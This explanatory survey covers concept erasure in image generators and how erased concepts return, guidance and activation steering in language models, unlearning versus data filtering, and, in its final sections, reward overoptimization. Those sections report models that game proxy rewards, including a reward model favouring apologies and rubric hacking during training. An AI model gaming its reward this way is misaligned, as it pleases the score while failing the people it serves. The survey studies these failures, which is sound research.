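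Some of these recoveries are weaker than they seem. In the strongest bicycle results, repeated frames filled the picture and the person requested in the prompt disappeared. Every style recovery involved Seurat, and the detector may have been responding to dots. When the researchers added "a pointillist painting" to the detector's labels, the share of ESD-x images labeled as Seurat fell from 94% to 19%, while the share for the original model's Seurat pictures fell only from 88% to 75%.

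The rates are also probably too high, because each is the better result from two ways of choosing layers, and the researchers had seen some test results before they settled parts of the method. They therefore ran a new test on cats under UCE with everything fixed in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none of 48 for the random direction and 21 of 48 for the original model. People recognised cats more often than the detector did. In a sample of 20 pictures, a majority of three raters saw a cat in 12, compared with 2 of 20 for the random direction. A pilot on the newer generator FLUX.1-schnell, with one dog breed and one erasure method, found little difference, at 11 against 8 of 48 pictures.

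The test may explain why so few styles came back better than the edits do. When the researchers instead added the plain average difference between the original model's activations for the paired prompts, Monet's style returned in 88% of pictures under ESD-u, whereas the sparse direction had restored it in none. Those pictures had the brushwork but not the composition. A failure to revive a concept this way is therefore evidence only about the direction and layers that the researchers tried.

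### Training on something else

People who download a model often train it further, perhaps to add their own pet or a house style. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods, then trained each edited model briefly on four pictures of a dog. After training with DreamBooth, a popular technique for teaching a generator a new subject, the share of test pictures showing guns rose from 2% to 24% in the model edited with ESD and from 8% to 10% in the one edited with UCE. Two other training techniques raised ESD's rate less, to 6% and 10%. The rates for guns under ordinary prompts are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so UCE's rise under DreamBooth may be a single picture.

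UCE's erasure lasted better for some concepts than for others. After the same training on dog pictures, Van Gogh's style stayed at 2% under UCE and rose from 2% to 8% under ESD. Nudity, however, rose from 28% to 54% under UCE and only from 44% to 50% under ESD. A likely reason is that UCE redirects particular words. The sample prompts for Van Gogh all name him, while those for nudity describe portraits and paintings without using the redirected word.

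Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (*Unstable Unlearning*, 2024) found that erased concepts came back much more when the later training stayed within the same category. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. They tested seven erasure methods, including EraseDiff, which also works by training. The table gives rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after the further training. The three objects are cars, ships and birds, and "unsafe content" covers self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

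| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Further training almost completely undid ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects but hardly changed UCE's. UCE's rate of unsafe content also stayed stable, but this is weak evidence of lasting erasure because UCE had barely suppressed that content to begin with. After the researchers erased ten celebrities with MACE, just 20 training steps brought some of them back. Some erased objects also appeared when the prompt asked for something else. After further training, one model that could still draw aeroplanes produced a car, which had been erased, when prompted for an aeroplane.

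UCE's edits were the most stable under later training, but the concepts it erased were the easiest to revive in Lu and colleagues' completion test. Both results make sense if later training on other subjects leaves UCE's redirection of the concept's name mostly unchanged, so the suppression lasts, while the layers that draw the concept stay intact. An edit can therefore survive later training without having removed the concept.

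### Why unrelated training undoes an edit

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return of concepts with a linear diffusion model, in which the noise prediction is a matrix times the noisy image. The idea is visible in a single direction of image space. Suppose the edit has set the network's response W in that direction to zero. Further training reduces the average of (W·z − ε)², where z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε as before. At W = 0, the slope of this loss is

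−2 · (mean of z·ε) = −2 · √(1 − α)

The image x drops out because it is independent of the noise. The slope is never zero while there is any noise, so training starts to restore the response at once. If nothing interferes, the response settles at

W = √(1 − α) / (αv + 1 − α)

where v is the variance of the new training images in that direction. At α = 0.64, W moves from 0 to 0.6 if v = 1 and to about 1.4 if v = 0.1. Directions in which the new images hardly vary therefore change the most.

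With many directions, the new training may overlap only partly with the erased ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the push into the erased directions is at least 2 · √(1 − α) · √γ, where γ is the smallest overlap of any training direction with the erased ones. They conclude that any overlap makes some return of the concept inevitable, but the bound falls to zero if even one training direction has no overlap.

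The formulas also contain no term for the erased concept. A model that had never learned it would get the same updates, and W would settle at a value that depends only on the new images. The linear model explains why later training can reopen directions that an edit had closed, but not how a particular actor's face comes back when the training pictures show other people. That information has to come from weights that the edit left intact, which a single matrix can't represent.

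Li, Xiong and colleagues looked for the cause in attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Some heads change little during further training of the original model. When edited models were trained further, the outputs of these stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads. The researchers therefore designed SHACE, an erasure method that leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged.

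After the training on dog pictures, guns appeared in 6% of SHACE's pictures, compared with 34% for a version that protected no heads. Both versions had started at 0%. But the rate was 4% when 30 randomly chosen heads, or the 30 least stable ones, were protected instead. So under ordinary prompts, protecting heads helped, but choosing the stable ones added no benefit. The choice mattered only for prompts designed to defeat the edit, against which protecting the stable heads worked clearly better. Li, Xiong and colleagues say that neither their method nor existing ones can guarantee anything if the later training pictures show the erased concept itself.

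### Information supplied by the tests

A critic could object that many of these tests give the model part of the concept they are meant to detect. A picture begun by the original model may already contain the outline of a church, and the inpainting test leaves most of the church visible. SAE-Audit's directions come from the original model's response to cats. The edited model might produce the concept by combining this information with general drawing ability, without having kept any specific knowledge of the concept.

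Shi, Wei and colleagues have direct evidence that the supplied information matters. They took a model with cats erased by ESD-x and applied the cat direction to 40 prompts for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of the pictures, compared with 3 when they used a random direction and 2 when they added nothing. On prompts for trucks, cats appeared in 5 of 40. The direction can therefore produce cats even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

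The direction is the same at every position in the picture, so it can't specify where a cat's ears go. The network must supply the arrangement, perhaps from what it has kept about cats or from what it has learned about furry animals in general. In another control, directions built from features that the edit had left alone brought the concept back in an average of 4% of pictures, compared with 22% for the weakened features when layers were chosen the same way. Recovery therefore depended on replacing a signal that the edit had reduced. The rest of the network could still use that signal, but this doesn't establish that it had kept knowledge of the concept.

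Tests that reconstruct a given picture from a suitable starting noise are even harder to interpret. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested a model with churches erased on a picture of a church cut into patches and shuffled. The model reproduced the shuffled picture too, although no training would have taught it that this was a church. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even a randomly initialised network can reproduce a target picture under such a test, so a close reconstruction alone does not prove that a model still has knowledge of the concept.

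Of these tests, training on the erased concept gives the model the most information about it. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) restored erased concepts by training edited models on pictures of them, and concluded that the underlying representations had often survived. But they used DreamBooth, which is designed to teach models subjects they have never seen, so without a comparison with a model that never had the concept, their result is weak evidence that the representations survived.

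The objection is much weaker against two of the other tests. The noise test adds random noise, which carries no information about churches. Keeping the best of 24 pictures adds some information, but at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, which is far too little to describe a church. Shi, Wei and colleagues repeated this test on their 67 combinations, using only pictures in which the edit had worked. A single attempt brought the concept back in 4% of cases, and the best of 24 did so in 39%. Some of that increase may be error, since the detector has 24 chances to be wrong.

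If an erased concept returns after training on other subjects, that is even stronger evidence that it was still in the weights. Four pictures of a dog contain no information about guns, and photographs of other celebrities don't specify an erased person's face. The evidence is weaker for objects, because pictures of other vehicles might supply parts of a car. ESD's rate for 100 erased celebrities rises from 14.4% to 95.0% after training on other subjects, so almost all the information about those faces must have been in the edited weights. By the standard used here, ESD and EraseDiff suppressed these people without removing them.

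The same test reveals little about UCE, whose erased celebrities did not reappear. The evidence that UCE leaves concepts in place is that it changes only what words contribute, and that the concepts return when noise is added. Gradient ascent and STEREO are harder to judge. They gave the lowest rates in the noise test, but Lu and colleagues show cases in which added noise brought back an erased concept after searches for unusual inputs had failed. If the classifier and visual inspection are right about those pictures, those models had not lost the concept entirely.

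None of these studies ran its test on a generator trained on ordinary pictures that excluded the concept in question. A random network is a poor substitute because it lacks the general drawing ability the objection depends on. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is not a clean substitute either. Its developers filtered its training images, but it still produced hundreds of pictures with exposed body parts in the test described earlier. Training a large generator twice would be expensive, but small ones would do for a first comparison. Researchers could train one model on all ten classes of CIFAR10 and another on nine, erase the tenth class from the first model, and give both the same half-finished pictures to complete. They could then train both on the missing class and count the steps each needs to learn it.

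## Steering language models by subtraction

Researchers have trained language models on text with one subject filtered out and compared them with models that learned the subject and later had it suppressed. The image studies lack this comparison. Subtraction during generation can also be used on text, though it can fail in different ways because language models write one word at a time.

### Guidance on the next token

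A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues (2024), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, compute these probabilities with and without the prompt and combine them by the familiar formula:

guided log-probability = unconditional + w · (conditional − unconditional)

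Each token therefore gets the weight p(token|prompt)^w / p(token)^(w−1), and dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. The unconditional pass leaves out the prompt. It needs no special training because language models learn from passages that can start anywhere.

The best scales are lower than for images, mostly below 2. Sanchez and colleagues tested a small code-writing model on 164 programming tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed the tests.

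| Scale w | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

Mild guidance slightly raises the success rate for a single attempt but already lowers it over 100 attempts. Many tasks that the model occasionally solved without guidance were never solved with it. This is better evidence of lost variety than most image metrics provide, because only working programs count. However, the differences are small, and the whole fall in the last column is about seven tasks.

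A negative prompt replaces the empty one, as in image generators. Sanchez and colleagues used a chatbot's default instruction as the negative prompt and an edited version, such as one asking for a sad response, as the positive prompt. Subtraction cancels what the two instructions share and exaggerates the sadness. At w = 3, human raters judged that the guided response followed the instruction better 75% of the time, and found it about as relevant to the user's question as the unguided one. A higher scale probably works here because the two prompts are nearly identical, so their predictions differ little.

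### Subtracting another model's predictions

The prediction to subtract can also come from a different model. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained one copy of GPT-2 on toxic online comments (the anti-expert) and another on harmless comments from the same source (the expert). They used both to steer an ordinary GPT-2:

steered logits = base + α · (expert − anti-expert)

They also tried using the base model as its own expert. The formula becomes base + α · (base − anti-expert), which is guidance with extra strength α and the toxic model in place of the negative prompt. The table shows results for α = 2, from 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Perplexity is lower when a larger model assigns the text higher probability, which suggests that the text is more fluent.

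| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences, relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Subtracting the toxic model alone doubled perplexity and reduced variety, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a poorer contrast between the two models. The toxic model has learned the style and usual topics of online comments as well as their toxicity, so subtracting it pushes the text away from all three. An expert trained on harmless comments shares the style, so the difference between the expert and the toxic model is closer to toxicity alone.

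Contrastive decoding, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, subtracts the log-probabilities of a small language model from those of a large one. The subtraction is meant to improve the text in general by avoiding the repetition and vagueness common in small models' output. Autoguidance later used a weaker model in much the same way for images.

### Implausible tokens

All these formulas give a high weight to a token that is much more probable under one prediction than under the other, even when both probabilities are tiny. Suppose a sensible token has probability 0.6 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. At w = 3 its weight is 0.6³/0.3² = 2.4. An implausible token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 gets a weight of 0.001³/0.00001² = 10. Guidance therefore makes the sensible token only about a quarter as likely as the implausible one, although it is 600 times as likely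 with the prompt alone.

The order flips at a scale of about 2.6 in this example. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and a model's estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable, so a few tokens may have huge ratios by accident.

Discarding implausible tokens before subtracting avoids this problem. Contrastive decoding keeps only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the large model's top token. In the example, the threshold would be 0.06, which excludes the implausible token. Liu and colleagues keep the base model's most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%. The filter has to come first because, after the subtraction, the implausible token would rank highest and be kept.

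A cut-off cannot prevent a bad choice among the tokens it keeps. Liu and colleagues used a cut-off in every steered version, including the one that doubled perplexity. If every plausible token is unwanted, the model will still write one.

### Single tokens and whole texts

Guidance on tokens, like guidance on images, nominally targets the tilted distribution over complete outputs. Sanchez and colleagues derive their rule by multiplying the token weights together, which gives the right weight for a whole text. But at every position the sampler divides by a total that depends on the words already written, so its outputs generally don't follow the tilted distribution.

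Consider two-word texts that begin with "The" or "A", each with probability 0.5 whether or not the model sees the prompt. After "The", the prompt raises the probability of "corgi" from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of "dog" from 0.5 to 0.1. After "A", it changes nothing. At w = 3, the whole-text weights are:

- "The corgi": 0.5 × 0.9³/0.5² = 1.458
- "The dog": 0.5 × 0.1³/0.5² = 0.002
- both texts beginning with "A", together: 0.5

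The tilted distribution therefore begins with "The" 74% of the time. The token-by-token sampler begins with it only 50% of the time, because the prompt doesn't change the first word's probabilities and the sampler doesn't look ahead. The sampler can also favour a first word too much, if that word fits the prompt but leads to continuations that don't. As with diffusion, applying the tilt at each step does not produce the tilted distribution.

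### Adding and subtracting directions

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network instead of its output probabilities. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long vector h, the hidden state. Steering adds a fixed vector v to it:

new h = h + λ · v

A positive λ promotes a trait and a negative one suppresses it. To find v, researchers usually run the model on texts that show the trait and texts that don't, average the hidden states for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Some methods use a single pair of prompts, or the direction a linear classifier learns when it separates the two groups.

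In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions of this kind for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait and generates the contrasting examples automatically. Developers can also use the vectors to monitor a model or to counteract a trait that further training accidentally introduced.

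The effect of v is easiest to follow at the last layer. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the model computes each token's logit as the dot product of h with that token's vector u. Adding λ · v therefore multiplies the token's weight by exp(λ · u·v). If u·v is 0.5, the factor is 2.7 at λ = 2 and about 22,000 at λ = 20. This factor is the same in every context, unlike the ratio used in guidance, so a large λ can outweigh the effect of the user's question. Steering usually happens at earlier layers, where no formula this simple describes the result.

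A constant shift can also push activations outside their normal range. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the shift with a map that adjusts both the mean and the spread of each activation. Suppose an activation has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on toxic text, and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 on harmless text. A constant shift moves a value of 3 to 1, two standard deviations above the harmless mean. The map moves it to 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, one standard deviation above the harmless mean, just as 3 is one standard deviation above the toxic mean.

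The strength λ of this method, activation transport, runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full map). At full strength, the method lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.6% on the small language model Gemma 2 2B, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3%. Shifting only the averages, without adjusting the spread, reduced toxicity just as much. The benefit was clearer in image generation, where Rodríguez and colleagues used the method to remove a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla. It removed them more effectively than an older steering method and preserved more of the requested scene.

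### The cost of larger coefficients

Increasing the steering coefficient strengthens a trait only up to a point. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used the persona-vector method to promote 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the trait grew stronger at low coefficients and then faded. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. The average includes settings that no one would choose in practice, so careful steering reduces coherence by less than this gap.

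The trade-off between steering effect and coherence also depends on the method. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared methods on the persona-vector traits with coherence held at 80. On Llama 3.1 8B, the plain difference of averages reached a trait score of 49.8, and a method designed to imitate the effect of a prompt reached 99.1. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tested subtraction directly by giving a model a humorous persona and then suppressing it. Changing only the attention heads that produce the persona preserved coherence better than changing a layer's whole output.

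It is less clear whether steering reduces diversity. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo 2 models towards four faults, including toxicity and sycophancy, at ten strengths each. They measured diversity by how well a set of responses to 100 prompts could be compressed, since similar texts compress better. In seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, the set became less diverse as steering got stronger, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The variety of vocabulary within single responses fell much less. Garbled, repetitive text also compresses well, so some of the measured drop in diversity may reflect a loss of coherence.

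Those experiments all added a direction, and subtracting one may degrade the text less. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares the vocabulary of steered and unsteered text. In a Qwen model, suppressing a feature with a coefficient of −500 left vocabulary variety at 94% of its normal level, while amplifying it with +500 reduced variety to 46%. But high variety doesn't guarantee coherent text. At −1000, one setting kept 95% of the variety although 31% of its outputs had broken down into loops or fragments.

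Steering in some directions even increases variety. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a test in which models had to list unrelated words. Each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its answers on average, and steering towards creativity lowered this to 18.9%. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) likewise finds that steering usually made generated text more diverse when the prompt contained no examples. Activation steering often narrows a model's output, but whether it does depends on the direction.

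### Unlearning compared with never having learned

The methods described so far leave the weights unchanged, so they can only suppress a trait or a subject. Unlearning methods train the weights, much as concept erasure does for image models. One of the best known, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the network to produce hidden states close to a random vector when it processes text on the unwanted subject, and to keep its hidden states for other text unchanged. Circuit breaking trains the network to make its hidden states for unwanted text perpendicular to the original ones.

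In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared circuit breaking with leaving a subject out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter used a list of technical terms and removed 8% to 9% of documents. They also applied circuit breaking to a model trained on the unfiltered text. On questions about biological threats, the filtered and circuit-broken models did about equally badly overall, and both kept their general knowledge.

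After further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken model quickly regained the missing knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve. The filtered models were trained on the same articles, so the articles cannot have supplied that knowledge. Circuit breaking must have suppressed it but left it in the model's weights.

The filtered models also resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject, more than ten times as many as the models with post-training safeguards did.

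The filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the objection to image tests that supply part of the concept also applies to text. Circuit breaking did block such answers, so it suppresses the ability to use what is in the prompt, which filtering leaves intact. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining the two gave the best protection overall, although no combination withstood both further training and a helpful passage together.

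Relearning speed gives a more graded comparison. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Among their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the one unlearned with RMU started with much worse predictions than the filtered ones. Yet it caught up with the unfiltered model using 13 times less text than a model trained with individual medical words hidden, and only 1.5 times less than a model trained without medical documents. The latter is a less suitable control because whole-document filtering leaves medical sentences in other documents, so that model had probably learned some medicine.

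Training can also make a model slower to learn a subject than one that was never trained on it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and used some of them for gradient ascent at regular intervals during the original training, which makes the model worse at predicting those documents. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle column shows how much worse each model was than one trained on unfiltered data at predicting the correct answers to medical questions.

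| Method | Increase in loss on medical answers | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The RMU model appeared to have the least knowledge, but it caught up almost as fast as the model with filtering alone. The model trained with gradient ascent appeared to have slightly more knowledge, but needed 20 times as much text to catch up as the model with filtering alone. This advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters. The damage to general text prediction was negligible, although predictions of biology answers got somewhat worse.

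A model that relearns a subject more slowly than one never trained on it meets the strictest standard for removal used here, but it doesn't necessarily contain less knowledge of the subject. Gradient ascent may have trained it to resist the subject, as in the image models.

The catching-up measure is also fairly shallow. 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, far too little to teach medicine, so a filtered model that catches up this quickly has probably learned mainly the style and vocabulary of medical papers. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the training and tested the models on medical questions, the token-filtered model finished level with the document-filtered model, but the gradient-ascent model stayed behind the document-filtered model to the end.

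## Reward overoptimization

Developers usually shape a language model's behaviour by training it on a reward, a score meant to reflect how good a response is. The score never exactly matches what people want, so past some point, further training can raise the score while the responses get worse. This is called reward overoptimization, or reward hacking in many papers.

### Training on a learned reward

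The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Most reward models assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

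If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, based on a limited number of comparisons by people who have biases and make mistakes. The model may learn to reward features that only happened to accompany good responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

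Developers usually limit the damage with a KL penalty. Training then maximises

mean proxy reward − κ · KL(tuned model ‖ original model)

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/κ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is a tilted distribution with the reward in place of log p(c|x). The penalty is meant to keep the model near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. It restricts how far the model moves but doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

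### Best-of-n selection

A simpler method leaves the weights unchanged. The model generates n responses to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

The KL divergence of this procedure has a short formula. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, according to its proxy reward. The original model's responses spread evenly over this range, and the best of n has the density n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the mean logarithm of that density for the winning response, which is log n + (n − 1) · (mean of log u). Since the mean of log u is −1/n,

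KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000, it is only 5.91. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, which isn't always the exact value. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers to a question, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

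### How gold reward rises and falls

Researchers need a measure of true quality to detect overoptimization, but asking people to judge enough responses is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimized a language model against each proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

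One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the gold model is clearly fallible too.

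Averaged over many questions, the gold reward followed two simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they are

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| Method | Peak at d = | Gold reward at the peak | Back to the starting level at |
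|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | 4 times the peak's KL |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β · exp(α/β − 1) | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 responses. The whole gain would be lost at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million responses. One caption in the paper incorrectly gives α/(2β) as the height of the peak instead of its location.

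Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there. Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

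Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty made training converge earlier but didn't change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but worse beyond some length. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy reward is true quality plus independent Gaussian error of equal variance, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average 1.5 points better, so a higher proxy reward still means higher quality on average.

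Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The study measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods well.

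Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model should help. If the constants stay the same, covering the distance d in k rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold reward compared with a single round. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

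More comparisons also allow more optimization, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for an idealised case in which the quality of responses follows a Gaussian with standard deviation σ:

gain in true quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-16, K = 1.84, which limits the gain to 1.92σ, and selection with a perfect proxy gains 1.77σ. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain.

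Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and choosing the best of up to 8,192 responses. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that range. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

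### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Kwa and colleagues consider a proxy reward that is heavy-tailed under the original model, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a tuned model can then have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily close to zero.

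Suppose a model's responses score above t with probability 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. Tuning the model to produce them 1% of the time, and otherwise behave as before, raises mean reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the original model. Tuning it instead to produce scores above a million once in 100,000 responses also raises mean reward by at least 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If those scores come from errors in the proxy, true quality barely changes, because nearly all the responses are unchanged.

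An exponential tail removes this loophole. If scores above t have probability e^(−t), producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and getting the same average gain from rarer, more extreme scores requires no less. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

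The reward models examined looked light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for ordinary chatbot text were close to a Gaussian. In a search for token strings that it would overrate, using the best string 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the mean reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about one model, but light-tailed scores don't prove that errors are light-tailed, and real errors are probably not independent of quality. The theorem shows only that harmful solutions exist, and training may not find them. A reward with an upper limit rules them out.

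Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out how these tails affect best-of-n when true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. With Gaussian errors, quality keeps improving towards the maximum as n grows. With exponential tails, it levels off, and with heavy tails, it eventually returns to the original average. If the errors are not independent of quality and vary most on the worst responses, even Gaussian errors can make best-of-n worse than picking at random.

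### Recent measurements of best-of-n

An imperfect proxy does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount and so still picks the best one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible patterns for true quality as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's theorem allows at most one turning point, but this seems to need an extra condition. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve can't turn more often than average quality does as the proxy rank increases, which allows several turns.

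Best-of-n depends heavily on the highest scores. At n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1%, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still choose badly. Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in public data with checkable answers. The data covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. All six exceptions involved writing code.

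On the coding task, only one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear rise and fall in accuracy, which peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at n = 32. For three others, selecting from more responses reduced accuracy from the start, by as much as 17.1 points. Best-of-n therefore seems fairly safe at ordinary values of n on tasks like these other than coding, but results up to n = 32 don't show what would happen with thousands of responses.

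### Recent measurements of training

Training can push a model much further than selection does, and several studies from 2026 found clear declines in quality.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. A weaker model judged the answers during training, and a stronger one served as the gold judge. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak, but ignoring a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the fall to 16.4 points. A constant bias in the gold judge couldn't cause these declines, because it would shift every score by the same amount.

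*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. When the rubric left out important faults, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges working without it preferred the original.

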